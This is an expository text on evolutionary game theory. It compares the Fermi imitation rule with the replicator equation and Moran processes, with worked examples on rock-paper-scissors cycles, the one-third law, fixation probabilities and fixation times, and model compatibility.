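For every β > 0, the mean-field equation and the replicator equation have the same interior rest points, meaning rest points with every strategy present. At an interior rest point of the mean-field equation, Σ_j x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2) = 0 for each i. If i is a strategy with the highest payoff, no term in its sum can be negative, so every term is zero and every other strategy must have the same payoff as i. Conversely, if all payoffs are equal, every term is zero and the population is at a rest point. Equal payoffs are also the condition for an interior rest point of the replicator equation. The same argument applies when some strategies are absent, if we consider only the strategies present.

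Stability near an interior rest point also carries over. Payoff differences there are small, and tanh(z) differs from z only by terms of order z³, so to first order the mean-field equation is the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. This linear approximation determines whether small disturbances grow or die out, except in borderline cases where it predicts neither. A mixture that attracts nearby populations under the replicator equation in this first-order sense also does so under the Fermi rule at every β, and a spiral makes the same number of turns as it closes in.

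At a rest point where strategy i is absent, every strategy present earns the same payoff π. If a few i-players arrive, their share grows at the rate tanh(β(π_i − π)/2) instead of (β/2)(π_i − π). The two rates have the same sign, so selection favours the same rare strategies at every β, but the tanh keeps the growth rate below 1.

These results require copying without mutation. Bladon and colleagues added mutation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The dynamics were qualitatively similar under the Fermi rule, the local update process and two versions of the Moran process, but a mixture of the three strategies became stable at different mutation rates, with the highest rate under the Fermi rule.

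### A rock-paper-scissors game with two outcomes

Since the rest points and their stability agree, any qualitative difference has to come from what happens further away from them. With three strategies, such a difference can arise. Consider a game in which paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, with these payoffs to the row player:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
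|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1.7 | 4 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1.3 |
| scissors | −1.7 | 1 | 0 |

The winning payoffs are 1, 1 and 4, and the losses are 1.7, 1.7 and 1.3. All three strategies earn the same, about 0.009, when 28.8% of players use rock, 49.8% paper and 21.4% scissors. Under the replicator equation, every population that contains all three strategies ends up at this mixture because the product of the winning payoffs, 4, exceeds the product of the losses, 3.757.

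To prove this for the present game, give rock, paper and scissors the weights c = 0.430, 0.744 and 1. Let S = Σ_j c_j x_j and y_i = c_i x_i/S, and let p_i be the value of y_i at the rest point. For the function V = Σ_i p_i ln y_i, the replicator equation gives

dV/dt = 0.0217 × S × Σ_i (y_i − p_i)².

V therefore rises until y = p. It has its only maximum there and falls to minus infinity at the boundary of the triangle, so every interior path leads to the mixture. (Suitable positive weights exist whenever the product of the gains exceeds the product of the losses.)

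Convergence is slow, because near the rest point each turn of the spiral takes about 7 units of time and reduces the distance to it by only about 3%. At β = 2 the factor β/2 equals 1, so the mean-field equation has the same linearisation and the same slow inward spiral.

Near the boundary of the triangle, the two equations disagree. The boundary forms a cycle in which paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock replaces scissors. To see whether it attracts or repels nearby populations, start close to the all-rock corner with paper at a small share δ. If paper grows at rate g, it takes a time of about ln(1/δ)/g to become common. Over this time scissors, which shrink at rate l, fall to a share of about δ^(l/g). Scissors are now the rare strategy that has to grow, and the same calculation applies at the all-paper corner. After a full circuit, the small share δ has become roughly δ^κ,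 where

κ = (product of the three loss rates)/(product of the three gain rates).

If κ > 1, the population comes closer to the boundary on every circuit. If κ < 1, it moves away.

Under the replicator equation, the rates at the corners are the payoffs themselves, so κ = 3.757/4 ≈ 0.94 and the boundary repels. Under the Fermi rule, each payoff a in the product becomes tanh(βa/2):

| β | product of gain rates | product of loss rates | κ | boundary cycle |
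|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000493 | 0.000467 | 0.95 | repels |
| 0.5 | 0.0457 | 0.0505 | 1.11 | attracts |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.273 | 1.33 | attracts |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.754 | 1.30 | attracts |

The boundary stops repelling at β ≈ 0.28. It repels under the replicator equation because rock's payoff against scissors is 4, but at β = 2 that payoff produces a growth rate of only 0.999, compared with 0.762 for a payoff of 1.

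At β = 2, both the interior mixture and the boundary cycle attract nearby populations, so the outcome depends on the starting point. A population that starts with 30% rock, 50% paper and 20% scissors spirals into the mixture. One that starts with 98% rock and 1% each of paper and scissors approaches the boundary cycle, and on each circuit it stays near each corner about 1.3 times as long as on the previous circuit. An unstable closed orbit separates the two kinds of path. Under the replicator equation, both populations reach the mixture.

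The Moran process with exponential fitness behaves differently again near the boundary. At β = 2, paper grows at rate exp(2) − 1 ≈ 6.4 among rock players, and rock grows at rate exp(8) − 1 ≈ 2,980 among scissors players, while every loss rate is below 1. The boundary cycle therefore repels, although the fixation probabilities between each pair of strategies are the same as under the Fermi rule.

### Noise in a large but finite population

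In a finite population, chance moves the shares away from the mean-field path. For two strategies, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco approximate the process by adding a noise term:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) ξ(t).

Here ξ(t) is white noise, a random disturbance with mean zero that is uncorrelated over time. Its coefficient follows from the probability that a step changes the number of cooperators. This probability is x(1 − x), whatever the payoffs and β, because the copying probabilities in the two directions add up to one. Each change moves the share of cooperators by 1/N, and there are N steps per unit of time, so the variance per unit of time is x(1 − x)/N. When half the population cooperates, the noise typically moves the share by about 0.05 per unit of time if N = 100, and by about 0.005 if N = 10,000.

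For several strategies, the noise in share i has variance x_i(1 − x_i)/N, and the noises in shares i and j have covariance −x_i x_j/N. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, derived these terms for the local update process. They also hold for the Fermi rule, because both rules have copying probabilities that add up to one. In the Moran process, the noise also depends on payoffs.

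Under weak selection, the shares take a time of about 1/β to change substantially, and noise accumulates to about 1/√(βN) over that time. The replicator equation is therefore a good approximation only if β is small and βN is large. With β = 0.01, a population of 100 drifts almost at random, while one of a million follows the equation to within about 0.01. Traulsen and Hauert likewise recover the replicator result when βN is much larger than 1. The weak-selection formula for fixation probabilities in the previous section applies instead when βN is small.

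Noise can also have a much larger effect than expected from its coefficient. Near a weakly stable spiral, the population returns to equilibrium so slowly that disturbances build up. In the rock-paper-scissors game at β = 2, the linearised equation with noise gives the share of rock a standard deviation of about 5.6/√N around the mixture, twelve times what the noise contributes in one unit of time. The standard deviation is 0.056 for N = 10,000 and 0.18 for N = 1,000, and the larger value is enough to carry the population out of the mixture's basin of attraction.

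Bladon and colleagues studied this effect in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with mutation. The deterministic equations predict a steady mixture, but simulations with 10,000 players showed persistent oscillations between cooperation and defection. The amplitude of these oscillations shrinks as 1/√N, but for some parameters it remains large in populations of up to about 10,000.

### How long the approximation lasts

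Benaïm and Weibull proved how closely a large population follows its mean-field equation. Their theorem covers processes in which one player at a time may switch strategy, with probabilities that depend continuously on the shares. Fix a time T and a tolerance ε. For large enough N, the probability that any share strays from the deterministic path by ε or more at some point up to time T is at most

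2m exp(−ε²cN),

where m is the number of strategies minus one and c is a positive constant that does not depend on N. As N grows, this bound falls exponentially to zero. The random path and the deterministic path start from the same shares, and time is again measured in units of N steps. (Strictly, the theorem requires switching probabilities that do not depend on N, so applying it to payoffs without self-play needs a correction of order 1/N.)

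The constant c depends on T. In Benaïm and Weibull's proof it is

c = exp(−2ΛT)/(8T(√2 + F)²),

where F is the highest speed of the deterministic flow and Λ measures how sharply its velocity can change between neighbouring states. If Λ = 1, extending the guarantee from T = 5 to T = 10 requires a population about 44,000 times as large. The bound is cautious, and actual populations may follow the equation for much longer, especially near a stable rest point. In simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the Moran and local update processes, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert found that both the variance and the average deviation from the deterministic path fell in proportion to 1/N.

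For any fixed T, a sufficiently large population stays close to the mean-field path with probability close to 1. The theorem does not cover what a population of fixed size does as time goes to infinity. Without mutation, that population eventually ends up with a single strategy, even if its mean-field equation leads to a stable mixture. Benaïm and Weibull call this metastability. The time this takes grows exponentially with N, so fixation may not matter in practice, but the result still depends on whether time or N goes to infinity first.

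In the rock-paper-scissors game, one strategy can take over a finite population quickly when the population is near the boundary cycle. Suppose the population starts with 98% rock and 1% each of paper and scissors, at β = 2. Under the mean-field equation, the share of scissors falls to about 0.0001 while paper replaces rock, and then recovers. In a population of 1,000, that share is a tenth of a player, so the ten initial scissors players are likely to disappear on the first circuit. Paper then takes over because it beats rock.

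## When does selection favour a single mutant in a finite population?

Under the replicator equation, the fate of a rare strategy depends only on whether it earns more than the residents. In a finite population, a single mutant can disappear although it earns more, or take over although it starts out earning less. "Selection favours the mutant" can therefore mean three different things:

- The mutant can invade: it earns more than the residents while it is alone.
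- The mutant beats the neutral benchmark: its fixation probability is above 1/N.
- The mutant's strategy replaces the residents' strategy more often than the reverse.

In dominance games the three criteria agree once the population is large, but in coordination games they can disagree. In a Stag Hunt with R = 6, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, the replicator equation has an unstable rest point at x∗ = 1/4, so cooperation dies out from any starting share below a quarter. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors also earns less than they do. Yet at β = 0.01 cooperation takes over from this single mutant with probability 0.0111, slightly more than the neutral 0.01 and 2.6 times the probability that a lone defector takes over from 99 cooperators.

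In a general game between strategies A and B, let A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B. If A is cooperation, these payoffs are R, S, T and P. As before, Δ_j is the payoff advantage of A-players when there are j of them.

### The one-third law

The fixation probability of a single A-player is 1/(E_0 + E_1 + … + E_{N−1}), with E_i = exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_i)). For small β, each E_i is approximately 1 − β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_i). The difference Δ_j appears in every E_i from i = j to i = N − 1, which makes N − j appearances, so

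ρ(B→A) ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × [(N − 1)Δ_1 + (N − 2)Δ_2 + … + Δ_{N−1}].

The mutant beats 1/N if the sum in brackets is positive. Its weights fall in equal steps from N − 1 to 1, and the average of j under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Since Δ_j is a straight line in j, its weighted average is simply its value at j = (N + 1)/3. Under weak selection, a lone A-player therefore beats the neutral benchmark exactly when A would earn more than B with (N + 1)/3 A-players in the population. In terms of the payoffs, the condition is

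a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For large N this becomes a + 2b > c + 2d, which means that A earns more than B when A's share is one third. Nowak and colleagues found this one-third law in the Moran process, which gives the same fixation probabilities under weak selection. In a coordination game the law is equivalent to x∗ < 1/3. The Stag Hunt above satisfies it, and the exact condition for that game is N > 8, so selection favours a lone cooperator only in a population of at least nine.

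In a coexistence game the rarer strategy earns more, so the same inequality requires x∗ > 1/3. Traulsen and Hauert state this threshold as 2/3, but their inequality gives 1/3. In the Snowdrift game with x∗ = 1/2, for example, cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up a third of the population, so weak selection favours a lone cooperator.

The one third comes from how the number of A-players changes after a single mutant appears. Without selection, this number is equally likely to go up or down whenever it changes. Starting from one, it reaches j with probability 1/j. Once there, it leaves j on average 2j(N − j)/N times before one strategy is gone. Multiplying the two gives an average of 2(N − j)/N changes at j. With 100 players, that is about two changes at j = 1, one at j = 50 and 0.02 at j = 99. Most mutants vanish early, so payoffs when A-players are few have more chances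 to affect the outcome than payoffs when they are many.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, derived this count for the Moran process, and it also holds for the Fermi rule because steps in which nothing changes don't affect it. They then counted the opponents that players meet. In a large population, players of both kinds meet B-players twice as often as A-players, so A earns (a + 2b)/3 on average and B earns (c + 2d)/3. Comparing these averages gives the one-third law. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, reached the same result in two ways by tracing players' ancestry backwards instead of following the mutant forwards.

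Nowak and colleagues used the law to ask how cooperation could start among defectors. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, they compared tit-for-tat with always defecting. Both strategies are stable under the replicator equation if the game lasts more than two rounds on average. Weak selection favours a single tit-for-tat player in a large population if the game averages more than three rounds. In small populations the game must last longer, averaging more than 6.75 rounds for N = 4 and 10.5 for N = 3, because helping a partner also helps one of very few competitors.

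### Which strategy replaces the other more often?

A strategy can fall short of 1/N and still take over more often than its rival does. Adding up the payoff differences in the earlier formula for the ratio of the two fixation probabilities gives

ρ(B→A)/ρ(A→B) = exp((β/2) × [(N − 2)(a − d) + N(b − c)]).

This is exact for every N and every β. All the differences now have the same weight, so the sign of the exponent is the sign of A's payoff advantage at j = N/2. For large N the condition becomes a + b > c + d, which is risk dominance. The intensity of selection affects how strongly the comparison favours one strategy, but not which one.

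In small populations, or when a + b = c + d, the finite-size terms determine which strategy is more likely to take over from a single mutant. The Stag Hunt in the opening section (R = 4, S = 1, T = 3, P = 2) has no risk-dominant strategy. The bracket is −4 at every population size, so a lone defector is exp(2β) times as likely to take over as a lone cooperator, or 7.4 times at β = 1.

Traulsen and Hauert list what happens in a coordination game as the payoffs shift in A's favour and x∗ falls. With weak selection and a large population there are four ranges:

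| x∗ | lone A-player | lone B-player | more frequent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2/3 | below 1/N | above 1/N | B replaces A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | below 1/N | below 1/N | B replaces A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | below 1/N | below 1/N | A replaces B |
| below 1/3 | above 1/N | below 1/N | A replaces B |

In all four rows, the replicator equation gives two stable populations with an unstable mixture between them. In the middle rows, selection opposes both replacements, but it opposes replacement by the risk-dominant strategy less.

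The link with risk dominance at every intensity is special to the Fermi rule and to processes with the same ratio of steps, such as the Moran process with exponential fitness. Suppose that hunting hare gives a payoff of 3.3 whatever the partner does, while the stag hunter's payoffs are still 6 and 1. Cooperation is risk-dominant, since 7 > 6.6, and under the Fermi rule a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector in any population of 14 or more. In a Moran process whose fitness equals payoff, the single defector is more likely to take over when the population is large. *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (Sample and Allen, 2016) shows that which mutant is favoured in this process depends on the logarithm of fitness, averaged over all mixtures of the two strategies. This average is 1.15 for cooperators and 1.19 for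 defectors.

Both conditions extend to games with more than two players. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, give the general versions for large populations. For three players, let a_k and b_k be the payoffs to A and B when k of the two co-players use A. A lone A-player beats 1/N under weak selection if

3a_0 + 2a_1 + a_2 > 3b_0 + 2b_1 + b_2,

and A replaces B more often than the reverse if a_0 + a_1 + a_2 > b_0 + b_1 + b_2. The payoff advantage is no longer a straight line, so neither condition amounts to checking a single frequency such as 1/3 or 1/2.

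### Evolutionary stability in a population of size N

Nowak and colleagues adapted the classical definition of evolutionary stability to finite populations. A resident strategy B is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N, written ESS_N, if a single A-mutant

- earns less than the residents, which means b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2), and
- has a fixation probability below 1/N.

Under weak selection, the second requirement reverses the inequality of the one-third law. For N = 2, both requirements reduce to b < c, so only the payoffs between players with different strategies matter. For large N, the first requirement becomes b < d and the second, in a coordination game, becomes x∗ > 1/3.

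In the Stag Hunt with x∗ = 1/4, cooperation and defection are both evolutionarily stable in the classical sense. In a finite population under weak selection, only defection is ESS_N when there are two or three players, both strategies are ESS_N when there are four to eight, and only cooperation is ESS_N when there are nine or more. Nowak and colleagues also describe a game in which B dominates A, yet only A is ESS_N in populations of up to 17, both strategies are ESS_N from 18 to 21, and only B is ESS_N from 22 upwards. Such reversals are possible in small populations because a strategy can lower its own payoff and still gain a relative advantage if it lowers the payoffs of its few competitors by more.

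A mutant can have a substantial chance of taking over even when the resident strategy is classically stable. If R in our Stag Hunt were 1,000 instead of 6, a lone cooperator among 99 defectors would take over with probability 0.27 at β = 1. Selection would oppose only the first step, from one cooperator to two, because two cooperators already earn far more than the defectors. Defection would still be a strict Nash equilibrium, and for fixed payoffs and β the cooperator's chance goes to zero as N grows, but a population of 100 is far from that limit.

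### How weak does selection have to be?

With the original reward of 6, the lone cooperator's small advantage over the neutral benchmark disappears as selection strengthens. For N = 100 the exact formula gives:

| β | lone cooperator takes over | lone defector takes over | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0111 | 0.0043 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0072 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 15,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁴¹ |

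At β = 1, a single cooperator's fixation probability is about 63,000 times smaller than 1/N, although the game still satisfies the one-third law. Cooperators earn less than defectors until there are 26 of them, and under strong selection they rarely reach that number. Cooperation is still risk-dominant. A single cooperator is exp(96) times as likely to take over the population as a single defector, because defectors earn less than cooperators until they make up about three quarters of the population.

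A lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only up to β ≈ 0.059. The limit on β is lower in larger populations, because the product Nβ must stay below roughly 6.6 for this game. At β = 0.01, the probability exceeds 1/N in populations of 9 to about 645. The relative advantage peaks near N = 250, where the probability is 18% above 1/N. Nowak and colleagues found the same humped curve for tit-for-tat against constant defection, with selection favouring a single tit-for-tat player only at intermediate population sizes.

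In Sample and Allen's treatment, the answer depends on the order in which two limits are taken. If β goes to zero first and then N goes to infinity, the result is the one-third law. If N goes to infinity first, then, leaving aside cases with b = d, a mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N only if b > d and a + b ≥ c + d. The mutant must earn more than its rival when rare, which is impossible in a coordination game, and the rival must not be risk-dominant. They proved this for the Moran process, and the Fermi formula leads to the same conditions. With either order of limits, the risk-dominant strategy replaces the other more often than it is replaced. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) likewise treats one third as a limiting value of a more general critical frequency when the random variation is very large.

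A mutant that fails the exact condition of the one-third law can't have a fixation probability above 1/N at any selection intensity β, while one that satisfies it may lose its advantage as β increases. Let S_i = Δ_1 + … + Δ_i, with S_0 = 0. A lone mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N exactly when the average of exp(−βS_i) over i = 0, …, N − 1 is below 1. The exponential function is convex, so this average is at least exp(−β × the average of S_i), which is at least 1 if the average of S_i is zero or negative. The mutant can therefore beat 1/N only if the average of S_i is positive, which is the law's exact condition under weak selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues make the same point about coordination games, where the share of starting points that must favour the mutant rises from 2/3 towards 1 as Nβ grows.

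### When a larger population helps the mutant

If a mutant has a constant fitness advantage or disadvantage, its fixation probability always falls as the population size N grows, because the mutant has more residents to replace. When payoffs depend on the mix of strategies, the probability itself can rise with N, not just its ratio to 1/N. Pires and Broom (2022), in *More can be better*, examined all 24 orderings of four distinct positive payoffs a, b, c and d in the Moran process. They proved that the fixation probability always falls with N for nine orderings, and they tested three more without finding an exception. For the other 12, it rose over some range of N for some payoffs. Those 12 are all six orderings for coexistence games, five of the six in which the mutant's strategy is dominant, and one for coordination games, in which the mutant is a stag hunter.

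A single stag hunter's fixation probability can be highest at an intermediate population size. In a population of two, it never meets another stag hunter before fixation. In a population of three, two stag hunters can meet while one resident is left, so the high payoff from hunting together can help. In still larger populations, the lone stag hunter spends too long among residents, and its fixation probability falls towards zero.

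The Fermi rule produces the same effect. At β = 1 in our Stag Hunt, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is 0.119 for N = 2, 0.122 for N = 3 and 0.104 for N = 4. If the reward is 20 instead of 6, the probability rises to 0.216 at N = 5 and N = 6, then falls to 0.006 at N = 100. Pires and Broom report that pairwise comparison can produce all eight curve shapes they found, including curves that fall, rise and fall again.

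In coexistence games, by contrast, the probability most often falls to a minimum as the population grows, then rises to a positive limit. A mutant that does best among residents benefits from a larger population, because the first few mutants then meet almost only residents. Pires and Broom found that the population size at the minimum is roughly inversely proportional to the intensity of selection, which may be why studies of weak selection had mostly overlooked the rise.

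## What happens in a finite population to a stable mixture of two strategies?

Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over a finite population, even in a coexistence game. However, because of the stable mixture, the fixation probability hardly depends on the starting point, and fixation takes an extremely long time.

### A plateau in the fixation probability

Traulsen and colleagues illustrated the first effect with the Snowdrift game (R = 3, S = 2, T = 4, P = 1) in a population of 20. Their β of 0.05 and 0.1, for summed payoffs, correspond to 0.95 and 1.9 with averaged payoffs. The exact formulas give these probabilities that cooperation takes over:

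| Cooperators at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.05 (summed) | β = 0.1 (summed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.142 | 0.0239 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.0240 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.179 | 0.0245 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.492 | 0.161 |
| Mean steps to fixation, starting from 10 | 535 | 4,500 | 83,000 |

At β = 0.1, starting with 15 cooperators instead of 5 raises the probability that cooperators take over by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both populations soon move to the mixture near 9 cooperators, and from then on cooperators have the same chance of taking over in both. The starting point matters only when one strategy is so rare that it may disappear before the mixture forms. A population with one cooperator reaches ten with probability 0.78, and cooperators take over from there with probability 0.024, so the overall probability that a lone cooperator takes over is 0.019.

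The plateau drops from about 15% to about 2% when β doubles. This looks odd, because the replicator equation puts the mixture at exactly one half and gives neither strategy an advantage. The exact ratio of the two single-mutant probabilities explains it:

ρ(D→C)/ρ(C→D) = exp(−38β),

which is 0.15 at β = 0.05 and 0.022 at β = 0.1. The 38 comes entirely from excluding play against oneself. If players also met themselves, each cooperator would earn 3 more and each defector 1 more. The payoff difference would then be 20 − 2j, these differences would add up to zero over the 19 mixed states, and the plateau would be at one half. Excluding self-play lowers the difference by 2 in each of the 19 states, or 38 in total. Traulsen and colleagues attributed the falling plateau to the resulting shift of the equal-payoff point from 10 cooperators to 9. At β = 0.1, a displacement of one player in 20 makes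 defection 40 times as likely to win from the mixture as cooperation.

The effect of population size on this bias depends on whether payoffs are averaged or summed. With averaged payoffs, the ratio is exp(−2β) for every N, so at a fixed β the plateau settles at 1/(1 + exp(2β)), or 0.12 for β = 1. With summed payoffs, the ratio is exp(−2β(N − 1)), and the plateau falls to zero as the population grows.

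### How long does the mixture last?

In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculated how long a single mutant takes to reach fixation, given that it does. In a Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, this time grows as N ln N in dominance and coordination games, more slowly than the N(N − 1) for a neutral mutant. In coexistence games it grows exponentially with N.

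The Fermi rule produces the same contrast. Suppose that half of 100 players initially cooperate and that β = 1 with averaged payoffs. Fixation takes about 1,000 steps on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section and about 4 × 10¹² steps in the Snowdrift game. If each player gets one chance a day to copy someone, that is ten days in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more than 100 million years in the Snowdrift game. With 1,000 players, fixation takes about 15,000 steps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more than 10¹¹⁰ in the Snowdrift game.

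Takeover is also fast in coordination games, although mutants rarely succeed in them. The few that do must pass the unstable point quickly, because selection opposes them until they reach it and favors them afterwards.

Antal and Scheuring also proved that, in any game, a lone cooperator that takes over the population needs the same average time as a lone defector that does so. Each path from one cooperator to all-C can be paired with a reversed path from one defector to all-D. The two paths have the same length, and their probabilities differ by a factor that is the same for every pair, so the whole distribution of times is the same for both successful mutants. The proof covers any process that changes the number of cooperators by at most one per step, including the Fermi rule.

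For weak selection, Altrock and Traulsen derived a simple correction to the neutral time in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*. With averaged payoffs and u = (R − S − T + P)/(N − 1), a successful mutant under the Fermi rule needs on average

2N(N − 1) × [1 − βu(N² + N − 6)/36]

steps. In coexistence games u is negative, so selection lengthens the wait from the start. In the Snowdrift game with 20 players and β = 0.05, the increase is 6%. The formula holds only for β up to roughly 1/N, and beyond that the exact time rises much faster. It also predicts that a dominant mutant whose advantage shrinks as it spreads will take longer than a neutral one, an effect that disappears under stronger selection. In small populations the classes of games can overlap in other ways too. Antal and Scheuring found coexistence games with T only slightly above R in which fixation is faster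 than neutral until N becomes large.

Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, studied the opposite regime, where βN is large. The population first settles into a metastable state, in which the number of cooperators fluctuates around the mixture. For the Snowdrift game with 100 players and β = 1, the standard deviation is about 7 players, so reaching either edge takes a fluctuation of about seven standard deviations. Under the Fermi rule, the typical waiting times for the two exits grow as

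- √N × exp[βN(T − R)²/(2(T − R + S − P))] for all-C, and
- √N × exp[βN(S − P)²/(2(T − R + S − P))] for all-D.

In the Snowdrift game both exponents are βN/4, so at β = 1 adding four players multiplies the wait for fixation by about e. A mixture in which one strategy is rare lasts a much shorter time. If x∗ is 0.9 instead of 0.5 and T − R + S − P is still 2, the smaller exponent is βN/100, so the population must be 25 times as large to give the same exponent.

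Assaf and Mobilia call these two waits conditional fixation times, but each formula gives the wait for one strategy to fix if the other could not. When either strategy can fix, the total fixation rate is the sum of the two separate rates, and the average wait is the same whichever strategy wins. This agrees with Antal and Scheuring's result that the conditional times are equal.

After the mixture has formed, the probability that both strategies are still present falls as exp(−t/τ), where τ is the mean time to fixation. The standard deviation of the fixation time is as large as its mean. About one population in ten reaches fixation within a tenth of τ, and one in twenty lasts longer than 3τ. A mixture that has survived for a long time is no closer to fixation, on average, than a new one. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) likewise finds broad, skewed distributions of fixation times under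 pairwise comparison and concludes that the mean gives only limited information.

### When do the two models have matching outcomes?

Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, compare the final fate of a large finite population with the destination that the replicator equation predicts. They use the Moran process and describe each game by its fitness potential,

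V(x) = −∫₀ˣ (π_C(s) − π_D(s)) ds.

Under the replicator equation, dx/dt = −x(1 − x)V′(x), so the population always moves toward lower values of V. A stable mixture is a local minimum of V, and an unstable one is a local maximum. In the Snowdrift game, V(x) = x² − x, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and reaches its minimum of −1/4 at x = 1/2.

The same curve determines the fixation probability. For large N it is approximately

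φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp(NβV(s)) ds / ∫₀¹ exp(NβV(s)) ds,

a continuous version of the sums of E_i used earlier. When Nβ is large, almost all of each integral comes from the highest points of V. In a valley with unequal rims only the higher rim counts, and the population almost always leaves over the lower one. The rims differ in height by V(1) − V(0) = (T + P − R − S)/2. If x∗ is above one half, the rim at all-C is lower, and the probability that cooperation takes over approaches 1 from every mixed starting point. If x∗ is below one half, it approaches 0.

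Chalub and Souza call the two models compatible if a function f exists with these properties:

- f never decreases, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.
- f(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every mixed population x.
- The replicator equation leads from X₀ to X∞ exactly when the fixation probability from X₀ tends to f(X∞) as N grows.

A population heading for a stable mixture must therefore keep a positive chance of ending in either uniform state. Dominance and coordination games always meet this definition. Two-player coexistence games meet it only if both rims have the same height, which requires R + S = T + P, or equivalently x∗ = 1/2. In all other coexistence games, the plateau in the fixation probability approaches 0 or 1 as N grows.

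The theorem assumes that selection weakens as the population grows, with β = N^(−α) and α between 0 and 1. Then β goes to zero while Nβ goes to infinity, as the replicator approximation requires. Selection and random drift would remain comparable in strength if α were 1, and drift would dominate if α were larger.

The result carries over to the Fermi rule because a Moran process with exponential fitness has exactly the same fixation probabilities. The theorem fits the Fermi rule better than the standard Moran process, because the error in Chalub and Souza's approximation vanishes over the whole range of α with exponential fitness, but only for α above 1/2 with linear fitness. In the Snowdrift game with linear fitness and α below 1/2, second-order effects of the payoffs multiply the ratio of the two fixation probabilities by roughly exp(N^(1−2α)/3), so the plateau disappears even for a mixture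 at exactly one half.

Under the Fermi rule with averaged payoffs and a fixed β, the exact ratio of fixation probabilities gives the same condition, because the ratio grows or shrinks exponentially with N unless R + S = T + P. With summed payoffs and a fixed β, the ratio changes exponentially with N in every social dilemma with a stable mixture at one half, because the self-play correction grows with N and favours defection whenever R > P. The 2006 Snowdrift game is an example.

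The condition x∗ = 1/2 is also fragile, because any change in the payoffs that makes one rim slightly higher eventually removes the plateau. Chalub and Souza encountered this when computing fixation probabilities for a symmetric four-player game. The probability from an even split must be exactly 1/2, but straightforward programs in Python and Julia returned values that approached zero as N increased, because rounding errors had made the rims unequal.

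### Games with more players

With two players, V is a parabola, so it can have equal values at 0 and 1 only if its minimum is at 1/2. With d players, V can be a polynomial of degree d, which allows equal values at 0 and 1 with the minimum elsewhere. In a three-player game, this minimum, which is the stable mixture, can be anywhere strictly between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, suppose that cooperators earn 0.64 more than defectors when neither co-player cooperates, 0.40 less when one does, and 0.24 less when both do. The stable mixture is then at 40% cooperators, and V has equal values at 0 and 1 because the three differences add up to zero.

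More generally, Chalub and Souza show that a game with n players is enough to match the final outcomes when one strategy's share of the mixture is between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. The required number of players grows without limit as that share approaches 0 or 1. A modeller who wants matching final outcomes for a mixture with 5% cooperators therefore needs a game with many players, although a two-player game produces the same mixture under the replicator equation.

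In games with more players, V can have several minima and maxima, and maxima of equal height do not always make the two models compatible. In one of Chalub and Souza's three-player examples, V reaches its maximum at both x = 1/4 and x = 1, with a stable mixture at x = 3/4. They report a plateau at 0.93 and classify the models as compatible. Their own theorem implies that the models are incompatible, because the smooth maximum at x = 1/4 contributes more to the integral than the equally high maximum at the edge. The value of 0.93 applies to a finite population, and the plateau rises slowly towards 1 as N grows.

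### What compatibility leaves out

Chalub and Souza's definition compares where populations end up and ignores how long they take. The difference becomes clear when S in the Snowdrift game rises from 2 to 2.1, which moves the stable mixture from 0.5 to 0.524. According to the theorem, the original game is compatible and the new one is not. The table applies the Fermi rule to both games, with averaged payoffs and β = 1/√N, and gives approximate values for populations that start at the mixture:

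| N | x∗ = 0.5: cooperation wins | x∗ = 0.5: mean wait in steps | x∗ = 0.524: cooperation wins | x∗ = 0.524: mean wait in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 1 × 10⁸ | 0.80 | 1 × 10⁸ |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.992 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4995 | 8 × 10¹¹⁶ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10¹¹² |

With 10,000 players, a disturbance of the mixture shrinks by a factor of e in about 4 million steps. The share of cooperators then typically stays within about 7 percentage points of x∗ for more than 10¹⁶ steps. Both populations would almost certainly remain mixed for a trillion steps, as the replicator equation predicts. The difference between the two games that the theorem describes appears only after that.

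As N grows, the plateau in the second game disappears, but the mixture lasts longer. For any x∗ strictly between 0 and 1, the exponent in the waiting time is proportional to Nβ, or N^(1−α) under Chalub and Souza's scaling. "Incompatible" therefore means the winner becomes predictable, but the mixture can still last longer than anyone could observe.

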